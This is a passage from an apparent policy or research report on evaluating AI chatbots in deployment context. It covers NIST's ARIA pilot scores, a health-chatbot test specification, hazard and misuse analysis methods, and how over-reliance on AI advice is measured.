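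Theofanos and colleagues classify the work itself into 16 activities that an AI system can contribute to, including information retrieval, recommendation, decision making, personalisation and monitoring. They defined these independently of technology and field, so that lessons from testing recommendations in finance might carry over to medicine. A health chatbot that explains fevers to a parent is retrieving information. If it lists three sensible options, it is recommending, and if it picks one, it is close to making the decision. An evaluator might score these activities by whether the parent found the right facts, whether the options were suitable and whether the choice was correct. Most chatbots do all of this in one conversation, and Theofanos and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of combining the measures into an overall score remains unsolved.

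### Turns, interface and version

A test that ends too early can make good behaviour look like failure. A careful chatbot may respond to a vague question about a child by asking the child's age. If the test stops after one reply, that chatbot has given no advice and scores badly, while a chatbot that guessed the age may score well. The number of sessions also matters for the interaction harms discussed earlier.

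The interface includes warnings, buttons and the amount of text that fits on the screen. In NIST's pilot programme on AI risks, described below, testers were to use one common interface that hid which application they were talking to. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that this makes comparisons fairer. However, a common interface also removes any protection that a provider has built into its own interface, such as a prominent emergency button, so it is better suited to comparing models than to testing the safety of finished products.

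The system version should identify everything that shapes the answers, including the model, its hidden instructions and any sources it searches. Otherwise, a provider could update the chatbot halfway through a trial, and the results would average over two different systems.

### Setting and outcomes

The setting covers time pressure, workplace habits and anything else around the user that affects what they do. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) suggests how an organisation could collect this information. It uses the hypothetical example of a rail operator that wants AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. The operator's recruiters have many applications to handle and have begun to trust the top-ranked names by default.

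The operator interviews staff, reads its own policies and produces a "Context Brief". This records the people involved, their decisions, the constraints on them and the ways the system might lead to harm. It also lists what is still unknown, such as how often recruiters override a ranking. The operator then uses the brief to choose test methods. Scripted tests can check the system's basic behaviour, but the operator may have to watch recruiters at work if it suspects over-reliance under time pressure.

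Holmes and colleagues suggest using a language model to summarise written policies, but warn that informal workarounds can usually be discovered only by talking to staff. Their example is hypothetical, and they have not yet shown that the process works under real deadlines and budgets.

The last part of the specification is the outcomes to measure. ISO 9241-11 defines "harm from use" as negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, whether to the user or to someone else. This does not obviously include discrimination or the loss of a skill, so an AI evaluation may need a longer list of harms. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring changes in people's beliefs and feelings, their behaviour during and after the conversation, and the quality of what they produce.

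Evaluators also need to count the harm done by too much caution. A health chatbot that sent every user to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would crowd hospitals with people who had minor illnesses such as colds.

### A specification for a health chatbot

Suppose a public health service offers a free chatbot. Its intended purpose is to help adults without medical training decide whether and how soon to seek care for themselves or a child. It also explains the labels on non-prescription medicines. The specification below covers three foreseeable users.

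| Part | Tired parent at night | User with limited English | User who asks for a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User group | Adult caring for a two-year-old | Adult who reads simple English and speaks another language at home | Adult with back pain and a cold |
| Goal | Decide whether a fever needs care tonight | Find out whether chest tightness is urgent | Find out whether it is safe to take more paracetamol now |
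| Prior knowledge | Knows the temperature, but not which other signs matter | Can describe the feeling, but not in English; does not know the local emergency number | Does not know that the cold remedy also contains paracetamol |
| Mode | Assistive | Assistive | Directive: asks the chatbot to work out the dose |
| Turns and sessions | Unlimited turns; may return when the child wakes | Unlimited turns, one session | Unlimited turns, one session; most will ask one question |
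| Interface | Public mobile page with its usual warnings and emergency button | Same | Same |
| System version | Current public release, unchanged during the test; no memory between sessions | Same | Same |
| Setting | 3 a.m., dark room, crying child, one hand free | Short break at work, nobody to translate | At home, with both packets in the kitchen |
| People affected | Child, parent, hospital staff | User | User |
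| Success | Parent seeks care as soon as doctors consider necessary, and no sooner | User can explain, in their own language, what to do and when | User realises that both products count and stays within the limit on the label |
| Harm | Delayed care or a needless hospital visit | User misses the instruction to call for help | Overdose, or needless pain because the chatbot refused to discuss doses |

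In all three cases, doctors would have to agree on the right course of action before the test. Otherwise, evaluators could decide afterwards that whatever most participants did was good enough.

If only the time of the parent's question changes, from 3 a.m. to 3 p.m., the correct advice may change too, because the family doctor is open. "See a doctor today" is clear in the afternoon, but in the middle of the night it could mean now or after breakfast. The evaluator therefore needs a different answer key. The test also needs different participants, since a rested volunteer cannot show how an exhausted parent reads a long reply. A scripted test could mention the time in the prompt, but few parents would think to type it.

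### The ARIA pilot

NIST has tried specifying interactions on a larger scale in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot produced the scores mentioned earlier for a travel planner, a television assistant and a meal planner.

In the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), each of the three scenarios was a proxy for a broader risk. The television assistant had to discuss a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user had reached, which stood in for protecting dangerous information, such as details of biological materials. The meal planner had to respect diets and allergies, a proxy for the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people. The travel planner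 had to give factual, feasible itineraries, a proxy for the risk that AI states falsehoods confidently.

The pilot tested applications at three levels. For model testing, NIST scripted three prompts for television, eight for meals and five for travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people received a short instruction, such as to imagine planning a meal around their own dietary needs, and could exchange as many messages as they liked. The plan allowed an application to adapt to a user within a session but not between sessions, so the pilot could not detect harms that take weeks to develop.

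The red teamers may not have been typical users. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the online event in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, but the organisers specifically invited people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers and security professionals.

Seven trained annotators then labelled 508 dialogues from across the pilot. They looked for rule violations, which included withholding permitted information or releasing prohibited information, and judged qualities such as usefulness and relevance. The work was difficult, and in the initial labels reported by NIST, annotators recorded a violation 185 times, no violation 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The calibrated labels contain 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations fell from 29%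 to 18% of the definite answers, although the two sets may not cover the same mix of dialogues.

Field testers also completed questionnaires. They rated the application's helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, reported whether it had broken its rule, and stated how much they trusted it and how likely they were to act on its advice. Testers did not have to cook the meal or take the trip, so the pilot measured what they intended to do rather than what they did.

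### Checking the scores

NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, in which higher scores mean more risk. Its published examples cover three of the seven applications and only one kind of risk, that the application may not be valid and reliable. The table shows the main scores, which should be compared within columns, not across them.

| | Travel planner | Television assistant | Meal planner |
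|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators' labels | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers' own ratings | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation, and the printed figures match it. The meal planner's field test score is the mean of the annotators' 3.56 and the testers' 2.03, which is 2.795 and rounds to 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels. For the meal planner, that is the 6.30 from scripted prompts, whereas a simple average would have been 4.16.

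The same rules apply at the lower levels, except that the annotators' scores are means of their answers to individual questions and the field testers' scores are medians. For example, the meal planner's five questionnaire scores were 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, and the table gives their median, 2.03. This method reproduces all three applications' scores to within rounding.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's large gap. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The first can explain only a little of the gap, because the annotators also scored the field conversations much lower than the scripted ones. The third seems likely to matter, since seven of the eight scripted prompts asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July,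 while field testers could ask about any meal.

The field test also changed the questions, the dietary needs and the length of the conversation, so the gap does not reflect only the effect of involving people. NIST would have had to keep all three the same to isolate that effect.

### What the index hides

Taking the maximum prevents a good result at one level from cancelling out a bad result at another. But the other levels can then change a great deal without affecting the overall score. If the meal planner's provider had halved its risk in field testing, the score would still have been 6.30.

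The averages do not distinguish annoying problems from dangerous ones. In field testing, annotators' answers to seven questions counted equally. The meal planner scored 7.42 for superfluous information and 2.50 for rule violations, which could include recommending nuts to someone with an allergy. Superfluous information therefore contributed about three times as much to the annotators' total as rule violations.

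The superfluous-information score is also odd because it barely differs between products. In field testing it was 7.41 for the travel planner and 7.42 for the other two, and in red teaming it was 4.69 for all three. Such close matches are unlikely to be chance, so these may be pooled figures. The score also affects the comparison between scripted prompts and field testing, because annotators answered this question and one other about content only in field testing and red teaming. On the five questions common to scripted prompts and field testing, the television assistant's score rises from 2.29 to only 2.88, rather than to 3.58. The travel planner's rises from 0.72 to 2.13, and the meal planner's falls from 6.30 to 2.84.

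The television assistant's overall score mostly reflects field testers' middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, each of which became a risk score of 5.00. The score for their reports of spoilers was 0.0, but this is a median, so it could be zero even if nearly half of them had reported one. Some may also have read a spoiler without recognising it, because they had not seen the later episodes. Annotators, who had reference material about the series, gave rule violations a score of 3.26.

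The example scores also leave out the questionnaire items on trust, reliance and intended action. Anyone who wanted to know whether people would follow a bad meal plan would have to look at the answers to those items.

NIST does publish the whole tree of scores, so anyone can discover these problems, which mainly affect readers who quote the top number alone. NIST also states that comparisons between the example columns are not meaningful, because each column is for a different application performing a different task. The meal planner's 6.30 and the travel planner's 2.88 therefore do not show which is safer.

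Giving every application the same task would solve only part of the problem. The index does not yet include a measure of uncertainty, and the user ratings come from just 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use it to describe applications, not to rank them. In September 2026, NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of this kind of evaluation.

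### Choosing among combinations

If each of the ten parts of a specification had only three options, there would be 59,049 combinations. Testing each combination with 100 people would take almost six million participants and cost about £13 million at the £2.25 per person that Bean and colleagues paid in their health experiment. Automated tests are cheaper, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. The first experiment by Kempermann and colleagues covered only eight topics, but pairing every question with every profile on its topic gives 432 pairs.

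Software testers often handle this by including every pair of options in at least one test, which would take only about 15 combinations here. This works well when two factors are enough to cause a failure, but it could easily miss a harm that occurs only when three factors combine, such as when a tired parent with limited English asks for a child's dose.

NIST partly relies on proxies. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said that both general and context-specific evaluations are important. For the ARIA pilot, the team chose impacts that could arise in many sectors, such as misinformation and flawed reasoning. Proxies make tests reusable and avoid exposing participants to real danger, but someone has to show that they predict the risk they represent. That is doubtful when television spoilers stand in for dangerous information, because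 developers train models specifically to refuse help with biological weapons, and probably few have put the same effort into withholding spoilers. In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues leave it to each round of ARIA to establish that its proxies are valid.

Another way to limit the list is to leave some parts open. ARIA's field testers chose their own meals and trips, which added variety that evaluators didn't have to plan. But two applications may then receive quite different requests, so comparing them fairly takes many more participants.

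For a single product, it makes most sense to start with plausible routes to harm, as Holmes and colleagues recommend. The provider controls the interface and the version, so it can hold them fixed and vary the users and settings that it does not control. The three health cases above are included because each contains a plausible route to harm. An exhausted user can miss a warning, a user with limited English can misunderstand an urgent instruction, and two medicines can contain the same ingredient. The provider can then use severity and likely frequency to choose which routes to test first, although it may know little about frequency before release.

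Any such selection leaves some people out. The health specification omits teenagers, people who consult the chatbot every night out of anxiety, and people who rely on a screen reader. If a provider lists these omissions, a regulator can question them.

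## How can misuse and mistakes be anticipated?

Providers can anticipate many mistakes before release by listing what users have to do and asking how each step could go wrong. They can find further problems by examining the organisation around the product, inviting people to try to break the product, consulting experts and studying what happened with similar products. These methods find partly different problems, and none can prove that the list is complete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

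### Use-related risk analysis

Medical-device makers have long had to deal with this problem, because a patient who sets an infusion pump wrongly can die even if the pump works correctly. IEC 62366-1 (IEC, 2020), a standard on designing devices that people can use safely, sets out a process for them. The manufacturer begins with a use specification, which resembles the interaction specification described earlier. It then identifies the parts of the user interface that matter for safety, the errors users might make with them and the hazards that could result. From these it writes scenarios that could end in harm, and selects some for a "summative" evaluation, the final test of the finished interface. While the interface is still changing, the manufacturer also runs "formative" evaluations to find faults.

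FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs and the devices that deliver them, divides the analysis into seven steps:

1. List every task involved in using the product, including understanding the instructions.
2. For each task, identify the errors that users could reasonably make.
3. Work out the harm each error could cause, both if it happens once and if the user keeps repeating it.
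4. Mark a task as critical if getting it wrong could cause harm.
5. Identify the design features, warnings or training that reduce each risk.
6. Decide how to test whether those controls work.
7. Update the analysis as the product changes and new risks come to light.

One example in FDA's guidance, which the agency still listed as a draft in May 2026, is an injector whose user has to hold down a button for 10 seconds. This task is critical because a user who lets go early gets too little of the drug and may lose control of their symptoms. To reduce the risk, the company tells users to hold the button until it clicks, and tests that instruction in a study with users.

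A use error, in this sense, is something a user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected and that causes or could cause harm. The definition excludes results caused solely by a device fault, but the user need not have been careless. This suits chatbots well, since a person who leaves out a symptom usually hasn't been careless.

A manufacturer can use the IEC process to identify the risks of "abnormal use", but not to assess or reduce them. The term covers only a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably do more to control through the interface. Scrolling past a chatbot's warning is not abnormal use as long as the provider could still put the warning first or shorten the reply.

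Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* points out that a deliberate violation within the manufacturer's reasonable control is neither normal nor abnormal use in IEC's terms. Much of the predictable misuse of chatbots probably falls into this gap, so an AI standard that borrowed those terms would need to close it. FDA's draft closes it by recommending that companies evaluate foreseeable misuse as far as possible, including use by people they did not design the product for.

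### Applying the method to a health chatbot

The table applies the analysis to the public health chatbot specified in the previous section. Every task in the table is critical because an error in any of them could delay care.

| What the user does | How it could go wrong | Possible harm | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to ask the chatbot | Asks it during an obvious emergency instead of calling for help | Ambulance arrives too late | Emergency button above the text box |
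| Describes the problem | Leaves out the most important symptom | False reassurance | Follow-up questions |
| Answers follow-up questions | Says no because they do not recognise a danger sign | False reassurance | Questions that describe what the sign looks like |
| Reads the reply | Stops before the warning | Misses an urgent instruction | Most urgent instruction first |
| Decides what to do | Picks the most comforting of several explanations | Delayed care | One clear recommendation |
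| Returns when things change | Assumes the chatbot remembers the earlier conversation | Advice based on half the facts | Reminder that each conversation starts afresh |

Evaluators can test for errors in answering a chatbot's follow-up questions by checking whether parents recognise trouble breathing. Participants watch a video of a feverish two-year-old who is breathing fast, with the skin pulling in below the ribs, and use the chatbot to decide what to do. When it asks whether the child has difficulty breathing, some may answer no because the child is not gasping. A written scenario would give participants the words that a real parent has to find, so the test uses video. Participants succeed if they decide to seek care as urgently as doctors agreed beforehand was necessary. Half of them could use a version of the chatbot that asks directly about the skin below the ribs, to test whether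 the more specific question reduces errors.

Testing for the mistaken belief that a chatbot remembers earlier conversations requires two sessions. In the first, participants ask about a child who has a fever but is drinking normally, and the chatbot advises them to wait. Later, the evaluators tell participants that the child has refused every drink and has not had a wet nappy for 12 hours, and the participants open a new conversation. A participant who thinks the chatbot remembers the child may type only "still hot, what now?" If the chatbot does not ask for more information and the participant decides to keep waiting, the test has found a dangerous error.

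This analysis depends on a complete list of tasks, which is harder to write for a chatbot, where users can type anything, than for an injector with a cap and a button. The table also covers only users who want advice about their own health or their child's, so it misses the clinic receptionist who uses the chatbot to decide which callers get an appointment.

### Misuse cases

Misuse cases are better suited to finding the receptionist, because they describe whole uses of a system instead of single steps. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea from computer security and defines a misuse case as a way an attacker or an intended user could misuse a system, maliciously or by accident.

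The provider first lists potentially beneficial uses beyond the one it planned. It can brainstorm, read published accounts of other AI systems and look at how people use competitors' products. It then lists possible misuses, using security catalogues and red teaming, and enters each case in its risk assessment. Barrett and colleagues suggest involving staff from product development, user experience, policy and ethics throughout, adding security staff for misuse and sales staff for beneficial uses. They recommend looking for misuse at every major stage of a system's life and revisiting the list at least once a year.

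Sales staff may be able to help anticipate misuse more than this division of labour suggests. A use can be helpful and still count as misuse under the AI Act, and the person who sold the chatbot to the clinic is more likely than a security engineer to know what the receptionist wants to use it for.

Barrett and colleagues mostly recommend catalogues of attacks, and they advise recording whether each case is an attack on the system or a use of the system to attack something else. A parent who misreads advice about a fever is doing neither. A team that follows the method closely could produce a long list of attacks and very few honest mistakes, even though the definition covers both.

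### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Some accidents happen even when every part works as designed and the user makes no mistake. Engineers developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to find these. The *STPA Handbook* contrasts STPA with the traditional approach of breaking a system into components and examining each separately.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Next, the analyst considers whether each control action could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or too short. Finally, the analyst works out why that might happen. Controllers need not be machines, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) includes training, human oversight and government regulation among them.

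For the health chatbot, the loss might be a child's death from delayed care. The health service decides where patients should go, the developer enters this into the chatbot, and the parent acts on it. If the health service closes a night clinic but tells the developer a week late, the chatbot will send parents to a closed clinic. A list of user errors would miss this hazard, because the parents did nothing wrong and the chatbot followed its instructions. The remedy is also organisational, such as a rule that no clinic changes its hours until the developer has confirmed the update.

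In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) found a similar hazard when they analysed an image generator for artists. The team that set the rules for filtering training data might send those rules to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that such problems rarely appear in the literature because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

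STPA does not focus on how likely a hazard is, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes, so a provider can end up with a long list of hazards and no ranking. The analyst can also overlook every hazard involving a person left out of the diagram, such as a grandparent who relays the chatbot's advice by phone.

Researchers have begun to run the analysis with language models, which could make it practical to repeat after every update. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and identifies new hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. A provider that used such a tool would still need someone to check the result.

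### Red teaming

Red teaming requires a working system, whereas the analyses above need little more than design documents. The organisers explain what counts as a failure, let people try to cause one and keep the conversations, which reviewers then sort by type and severity. This produces demonstrated failures, which are harder for a provider to dismiss than imagined ones and easy to turn into tests.

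The choice of participants affects which problems they find. A pharmacist knows which combinations of drugs are dangerous, but will probably describe them more clearly than a patient would. Members of the public write the vague, misspelt messages that the chatbot will receive in use, but may not notice that an answer is wrong, as happened with the spoilers in NIST's pilot. So it makes sense for the public to hold the conversations and for experts to review them.

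Red teaming is weaker at predicting honest mistakes than misuse, because someone trying to break a chatbot does not behave like someone who trusts it. Organisers can partly correct for this by giving some participants an ordinary goal, such as deciding whether a child needs a doctor. Even then, the share of conversations that go wrong does not estimate the failure rate in real use, because the participants and their tasks are not a random sample of real users and tasks.

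### Expert elicitation

Experts can also estimate risks for which there is little data. In a Delphi study, they give anonymous ratings and reasons, read what the others wrote and may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent colleague, and the reasons help separate real disagreements from misunderstandings.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. "Overreliance & unsafe use" ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them.

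The two rankings measure different things and come from partly different people, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, whereas everyone chose their top concerns from the full list. The severity scale also suits sudden disasters better than gradual harm. Its highest level begins at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and loss of skill is not among its ten kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture security-related harms at each level than gradual social change. Over-reliance's 20th place is therefore weak evidence that it matters little, particularly as the experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to it.

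The absolute probabilities call for more caution than the ranking. The experts gave every risk, including over-reliance, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

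The study's main limitation for a provider is that it ranks broad categories. The ranking could help a government decide which research to fund, but a provider could not learn from it that parents will misunderstand a question about breathing. A small Delphi study with nurses who answer a health phone line would be more useful, because these nurses learn which details callers leave out.

### Incidents and similar products

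Past mistakes are some of the best evidence about future ones. FDA recommends that companies identify products with a similar design, purpose, users, setting and labelling, and search safety databases and published studies for errors with them. For a health chatbot, these would include symptom checkers and other chatbots. A provider that read the experiment by Bean and colleagues would know to expect incomplete descriptions from users before testing anything.

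Similarity to an existing product can also reduce the testing needed. In one of FDA's examples, a company shows that its injector differs from an approved one only in ways unlikely to affect critical tasks, and the agency agrees that the company need not submit a new user study. This reasoning transfers poorly to chatbots because two with identical text boxes can give quite different advice, while injectors with the same button work in much the same way. Experience with one chatbot is better evidence of what people will ask another chatbot than of how that chatbot will respond.

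Incident records also miss harms that nobody connects with the product. If the man with the headache had reached hospital too late, his notes would probably have recorded a brain haemorrhage without mentioning the chatbot. Incident reports usually do not show how many people used the product without trouble, so a provider cannot calculate an incident rate from them.

### How many problems does each method find?

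Two studies compare STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that starts from individual components or steps. The analyst asks how each one could fail and scores the failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a priority number. This provides the ranking that STPA lacks, but it can place rare disasters below less severe failures. On scales of 1 to 10, a failure that scores 10 for severity and 2 on the other scales gets 40, while one that scores 4 on all three gets 64.

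Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to the image generator. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied them to a car's collision-avoidance system. The table shows how many problems each method identified.

| Study | What the analysts examined | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Preparing the image generator's training data | 22 | 22 |
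| Rismani and colleagues | Combining the generator with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| Sulaman and colleagues | Collision-avoidance system | 21 | 22 |

The two methods find similar numbers of hazards, but their lists differ. In the car study, they found 30 distinct hazards between them. According to the detailed comparison, FMEA missed 11 of these and STPA missed 8, although a diagram in the same paper implies that FMEA missed only 9. Either way, a company that used only one method would have missed more than a quarter of the hazards found.

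The analysts found no hazard involving human error with either method. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system needs little human input. But the system warns the driver and brakes only if the driver does not respond, so a driver might learn to wait for the brakes. The analysts rated a missing warning as negligible, reasoning that the automatic brakes would prevent a collision if everything else worked. They therefore used two systematic methods and still overlooked over-reliance, which seems an obvious risk in this system.

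The image-generator study is less useful for comparing the methods. One researcher led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other, and the authors did not intend the lists to be complete. Each analysis of one part of the system took 10 to 12 hours, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers. Teikari, in a review for the nuclear industry, also reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that older methods missed.

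None of this work compares hazard analysis with misuse cases, red teaming or expert surveys, and none of it concerns a chatbot. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for assessing AI risk often remain theoretical or specific to one field, without thorough testing in different organisations. A standard therefore has little basis for making any single method compulsory. But the car study supports using at least two methods with different starting points, and neither of its lists included human error, which suggests that one method should start from the user.

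### Estimating what remains unseen

A provider with a random sample of real conversations can estimate how much it may have missed. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find none in which a user plans to take a dangerous dose. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the reviewers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

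If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous plans, the upper limit on the rate of such plans is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", because the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. In a service with a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 dangerous plans daily. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a case. These limits assume that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they would notice only half, the limit from 3,000 conversations doubles to 0.2%.

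The rule of three works only for problems that reviewers know to look for. For kinds of use that nobody has listed, they can use the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose they sort 10,000 conversations by kind of use and find 300 that are the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next conversation will be of a kind not yet seen is then 300 divided by 10,000, or 3%.

The reasoning is that any conversation in the sample could have been the next one. If reviewers set each aside in turn and compared it with the other 9,999, they would find 300 with no match. In the service with a million daily conversations, about 30,000 a day would be of kinds absent from the sample. Reviewers cannot tell from the estimate whether these conversations are dangerous. The estimate also depends on how finely they sort, because treating "fever in a baby" and "fever in a toddler" as separate kinds tends to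 leave more conversations without a match. A provider should therefore fix its categories before counting.

Both calculations assume that the provider samples conversations at random and that future use will resemble past use. Red-team sessions and user complaints are not random samples. Neither are 3,000 conversations from 100 enthusiasts, which also contain much less information than 3,000 from different people. Even a good sample goes out of date when a flu outbreak or a new feature changes what people ask. Before release, the closest a provider can get to a random sample of real use is a limited trial with randomly selected members of the public. After release, it can draw larger samples from usage logs.

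### Foreseeability and general-purpose systems

These methods are easier to apply to a health chatbot than to a general-purpose assistant. One objection is that a provider of a general-purpose system can imagine almost any use, and if all of those uses count as foreseeable, the duty to consider misuse has no limit and no company can know whether it has complied. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technical difficulty that strengthens this objection. A provider cannot infer every use from its own design, because what these systems can do depends on context, how people prompt them, and the tools and other systems connected to them. Ziosi and colleagues still maintain that providers must look beyond intended uses.

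The AI Act and Guide 51 cover only predictable uses, not every use someone can imagine. A hospital manager could ask a chatbot for a random number to decide which patient gets a bed, but a provider has little reason to expect this. The provider has good reason to expect questions about symptoms, because people already ask search engines about headaches, as most of Bean and colleagues' control group did.

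A product's marketing and design also help predict how people will use it. A company that advertises its assistant as always ready to listen should expect lonely people to confide in the assistant, and one that lets users upload photographs should expect pictures of rashes. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification likewise take into account how a provider presents its product.

Some past predictions have held up well. In April 2024, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues wrote in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants could serve as counsellors and companions, and that people might turn to them when choosing life goals. People now use chatbots for all of these purposes. Gabriel and colleagues noted that developers were already working on relationship counsellors and artificial friends, so the prediction was not especially daring. But providers had access to the same evidence,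 which supports the reply to the objection. One successful forecast does not show how often such forecasts fail, though. A fair test would also count the uses that became common without anyone predicting them.

A provider can predict that people will ask about medicines, but not every combination of drug, illness and misunderstanding. It can cover many of these combinations by looking for patterns of behaviour instead of topics. People leave out facts, stop reading early and assume that the chatbot remembers them, whether they are asking about a fever or a tax return. Uses that depend on someone else's software are harder to predict, and the developer who connects that software to the model can usually analyse them better.

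A regulator could make the duty easier to check by asking providers for the evidence behind their lists. For each foreseeable use, the provider would record whether it learned of the use from a similar product, its own advertising, a feature of the system or an early test. It would also date each entry, because almost any misuse looks predictable after an accident. The provider would not have to list every imaginable use, but it would have to explain leaving out one that appears in its own advertisements.

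## How is over-reliance measured?

Researchers measure over-reliance by giving people AI answers they already know to be right or wrong, and counting how often people accept the wrong ones. They also need to count how often people reject right answers, because someone who ignored the AI completely would never over-rely on it. Both counts work well for questions with one right answer, but are much harder to apply to personal advice, long documents and systems that seldom make mistakes.

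The two rates are:

- Over-reliance = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers
- Under-reliance = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers

### A worked example

Suppose nurses on a health phone line decide whether each of 200 callers needs to see a doctor today. An AI system recommends yes or no, and a panel of doctors has already agreed on the right answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
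|---|---|---|
| Nurses accept | 150 | 24 |
| Nurses reject | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 160 | 40 |

Over-reliance is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and under-reliance is 10 out of 160, or about 6%. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so the nurses correct 16 of the AI's errors, but they also add 10 of their own. They decide correctly in 150 + 16 = 166 cases, or 83%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

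These nurses improve on their AI system even with an over-reliance rate of 60%, but many real teams do not improve on theirs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

Whether the team beats the AI also depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* is over-reliance and *u* is under-reliance, then for yes-or-no decisions:

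Team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

If the system improved to 99% and the nurses' two rates stayed the same, the team would be right only 93% of the time, because the nurses would still reject about 6% of right answers and would have few errors to catch. For the team to match the AI alone, the nurses could reject no more than 0.4% of its right answers.

Higher accuracy also makes over-reliance harder to measure. If an AI system is 99% accurate, 200 cases will contain two errors on average, and about a 13% chance remains that they will contain none. Evaluators would need about 4,000 decisions to observe 40 errors. Even then, if people accepted 24 of the 40, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, and the range would be wider if a few people made most of the decisions.

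Neither rate distinguishes serious errors from minor ones. Accepting a wrong "yes" sends a healthy caller to the doctor, while accepting a wrong "no" could leave a stroke untreated. Evaluators should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

### Answers before and after advice

A nurse who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. To see whether the AI's advice changed the person's answer, researchers ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let the person revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this kind of design. It comes from older research on how people take advice from each other.

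Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this design that many later studies have adopted. They exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The measures are:

- **Relative AI reliance:** when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, how often the person switches to the right answer.
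- **Relative self-reliance:** when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, how often the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose that, before seeing the 40 wrong recommendations, the nurses had the right answer in 25 cases and kept it in 16. Their relative self-reliance is 16 out of 25, or 64%. In the other nine of those 25 cases, they switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. In the remaining 15 of the 40 cases, they accepted a wrong recommendation that matched the mistake they had already made.

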